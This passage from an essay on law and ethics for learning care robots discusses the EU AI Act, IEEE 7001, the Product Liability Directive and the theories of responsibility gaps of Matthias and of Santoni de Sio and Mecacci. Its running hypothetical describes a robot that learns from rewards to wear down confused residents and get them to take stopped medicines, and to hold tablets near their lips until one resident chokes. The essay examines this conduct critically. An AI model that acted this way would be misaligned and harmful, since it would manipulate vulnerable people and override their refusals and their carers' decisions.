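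The AI Act's list of forbidden practices comes nearer to a moral judgement. It has applied since February 2025, regardless of the dates for the high-risk rules. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation, if this materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban does not require intent, so a manufacturer could not defend itself by saying that the robot had learned the behaviour on its own. If the care robot learned to approach confused residents when they were least able to resist, and got them to take medicines that a doctor had stopped, the ban might well apply. But if the medicines did the residents good, significant harm would be hard to show, and being worn down every evening might not count. The ban also involves no inspection before sale, so regulators can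 enforce it only after somebody discovers the habit.

Regulators arguably should not certify that a robot's way of persuading old people is ethically right, because experienced nurses disagree about this and certification would settle the question for every care home in Europe. The law could instead require each home to write down which refusals its robot must accept, and require the manufacturer to show that the robot complies. An inspector could check compliance without deciding the moral question, and families who objected to the rules would know to raise it with the home.

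Voluntary standards go further than the law on explanation. IEEE 7001, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, sets levels of transparency for autonomous systems, from 0 to 5, with separate scales for groups including users, the wider public, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. At level 3 for users, a person can ask the system why it just did something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, the person can also ask what it would do in a given situation. The standard defines transparency as requiring information that is honest and relevant to the causes of the behaviour, which is close to requiring a faithful explanation.

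For a care robot that changes every week, level 4 is probably the more useful. A nurse could ask every Monday what the robot would do if a resident refused twice, and notice a change before it affected any resident. Someone would still need to check the robot's answers against what it does. A high level also doesn't mean that the robot behaves well, since it could honestly explain that it was asking a resident again because nobody would complain.

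### A gap in responsibility

Suppose the care robot has learned to hold the tablet close to a resident's lips, because this often gets the resident to take it. One evening a confused resident takes it without water and chokes. The manufacturer tested the robot carefully and never saw it do this. The care home followed the instructions, the nurse was with someone else, and a visitor had told the robot that the resident always says no at first. The resident's daughter wants to know who is to blame.

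The philosopher Andreas Matthias thought that there might be nobody. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), he argued that machines which learn put their makers and operators in a new position. The argument runs:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have control over it.
2. They have control over it only if they can predict what it will do.
3. When a machine goes on learning, its maker and operator can no longer predict what it will do.

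So neither is responsible for what it does. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close. His third premise is much like the one Alaieri and Vellino used in 2016 to conclude that people have less reason to trust the robot. Matthias concluded from his that people have less right to blame anyone.

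The third premise is too broad, because a maker who cannot predict a robot's single acts can still predict how often it will do something and what limits it will stay within. If a fixed limit on how close the gripper can come to a face would have prevented an injury, the maker can't claim that the robot's learning made the injury unforeseeable. The premise fits best when no one thought of a limit that would have prevented the harm, and the harm is too rare to show up in tests.

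People can also control things that they cannot predict in detail, which casts doubt on the second premise. A shepherd doesn't know which way the dog will turn next but can call it off. A nurse who stands beside the robot with a stop button has similar control. But she loses most of it when she leaves the room, and a care home that bought the robot to save her time will want her to work elsewhere.

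### Choosing an unpredictable robot

Another reply is that, although nobody could have predicted the accident, whoever chose to put the robot beside confused people is responsible because they could have foreseen that it would behave unpredictably. Similarly, we blame a drunk driver for a crash, even though he could no longer control the car, because he could control whether to drink before driving.

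This works well against recklessness. If the manufacturer let the robot learn how to hold a pill near someone's mouth when a fixed rule would have worked as well, it put other people at risk for little benefit. The same goes for a care home that switched on learning without asking what the robot could learn.

It works less well when everyone was careful. Suppose the manufacturer set sensible limits, tested every update and warned the home, and the home supervised the robot better than most. Using the robot may then have been reasonable, perhaps because the residents would otherwise have missed more doses. If so, nobody did wrong, and the choking was an accident. The absence of a culprit, which Matthias's supporters might call a gap, is a problem only if someone ought to be to blame. Other useful things also occasionally hurt people without anyone being at fault, as when a well-tested drug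 has a side effect that nobody had seen before.

Responsibility also depends on who had the information. The home's manager chose the robot partly on the manufacturer's word. If the manufacturer knew that updates sometimes made the robot more insistent and didn't say so, it bears most of the responsibility for that choice. The duties to document planned changes and monitor the robot therefore affect blame as well as safety, because they make it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know.

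### Paying without blame

The daughter may need money for her mother's treatment whether or not anyone was at fault. Marino and Tamburrini pointed out in a 2006 reply to Matthias that the law can make people pay for damage they did not control, for instance because they profit from the activity that caused it. Lawyers call this strict liability.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, applies strict liability to software and to products that learn. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless.

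Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. Recital 32 states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should therefore remain liable for the harm it causes. This is almost the reverse of Matthias's conclusion that unpredictability releases the maker from responsibility, because the directive treats unpredictability as something the maker put into the product.

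The manufacturer of the care robot might try several defences:

- **"The robot was safe when we sold it."** This normally helps a manufacturer if the defect arose later. It fails if the defect comes from software that was still under the manufacturer's control, including updates, and a manufacturer that can send updates to the robot generally keeps that control.
- **"The visitor taught it."** If a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer still owes the injured person full compensation, though it may be able to recover some of it from that other person.
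- **"Nobody could have known."** A manufacturer can escape liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover while the product was under its control. The test is what anyone could have discovered, not what this company foresaw, and engineers have known for years that robots learn bad habits from rewards. Member states may also abolish this defence.

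The daughter would have trouble proving a defect in a neural network, so the directive makes it easier for her to prove her case. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, once she has shown that they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to disprove them. She could win even if no one ever found out why the robot held the tablet where it did, an explanation that Alaieri and Vellino thought indispensable.

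A robot's learning might also restart the time limit on claims. Claims normally expire ten years after the product came onto the market, but a substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, and Recital 40 mentions continuous learning as one possible cause of such a modification.

The directive covers only some of the harm a care robot might do. It compensates for death, injury, medically recognised damage to psychological health, damaged property and lost data. If the robot presses a resident every night until she gives in, and her blood pressure improves as a result, she has suffered none of these. If she has been wronged, she has to rely on other law. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to bring fault-based claims against users and makers of AI.

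### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that this debate has been too narrow from the start. Matthias asked who is to blame, but taking blame is only one of the ways people can answer for a robot, and each way can fail without the others failing.

Blame is the first of the four, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call its absence a culpability gap. They think the gap predates learning machines. Large organisations have long done harm through so many people that each has an excuse, and the same can happen with a robot that has a manufacturer, a software supplier, a home and several teachers. If such excuses become routine, they warn, people have less reason to be careful, victims may go without compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat. In the choking case, the obvious scapegoat would be the nurse,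 because she was nearest.

A moral accountability gap opens when people can't explain to one another why they acted. The daughter may ask the nurse why her mother had to be asked three evenings in a row, without wanting anyone punished. If the nurse can say only that the robot does that, a payment from the manufacturer would not give the daughter the explanation she wants.

If a town council runs the home, it also owes the public an account of how it treats residents. It cannot easily give one if a private company designed the reward, holds the recordings and calls both trade secrets. The council could reduce this public accountability gap by writing access to the tests and records into the purchase contract.

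The fourth gap, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the active responsibility gap, concerns the duty to prevent future harm. People who design or use a robot have a duty to see that it doesn't harm others, but they may lack the awareness, ability or motivation to fulfil it. For example, an engineer may work for a year on the number of tablets swallowed without thinking of this work as a decision about how to treat old people.

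Continued learning contributes more to the culpability gap than to the moral accountability gap. It adds people who may have influenced the robot, and the maker can argue that it did not test the version that caused harm. The moral accountability gap depends more on whether people can understand the robot than on whether it is still learning. The nurse may be unable to explain a frozen network's decision to the daughter, but could explain one based on a readable tally, even if the tally changed every week.

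This classification also shows which problems legal reform can leave unsolved. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the belief that new liability rules would solve the problem "legal solutionism". The Product Liability Directive gives manufacturers a financial reason to prevent injuries, which helps with active responsibility as well as compensation. It gives them much less reason to care whether residents feel bullied, because nobody can claim compensation for that.

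They propose designing the whole arrangement, including its people and organisations, for "meaningful human control", so that it responds to the relevant human reasons and matches what the people in it are able to do. In a nursing home, this could mean that one named person must approve each update and can refuse it. This approval would provide little control unless that person had time to study what the update changes and a manager who would accept a refusal.
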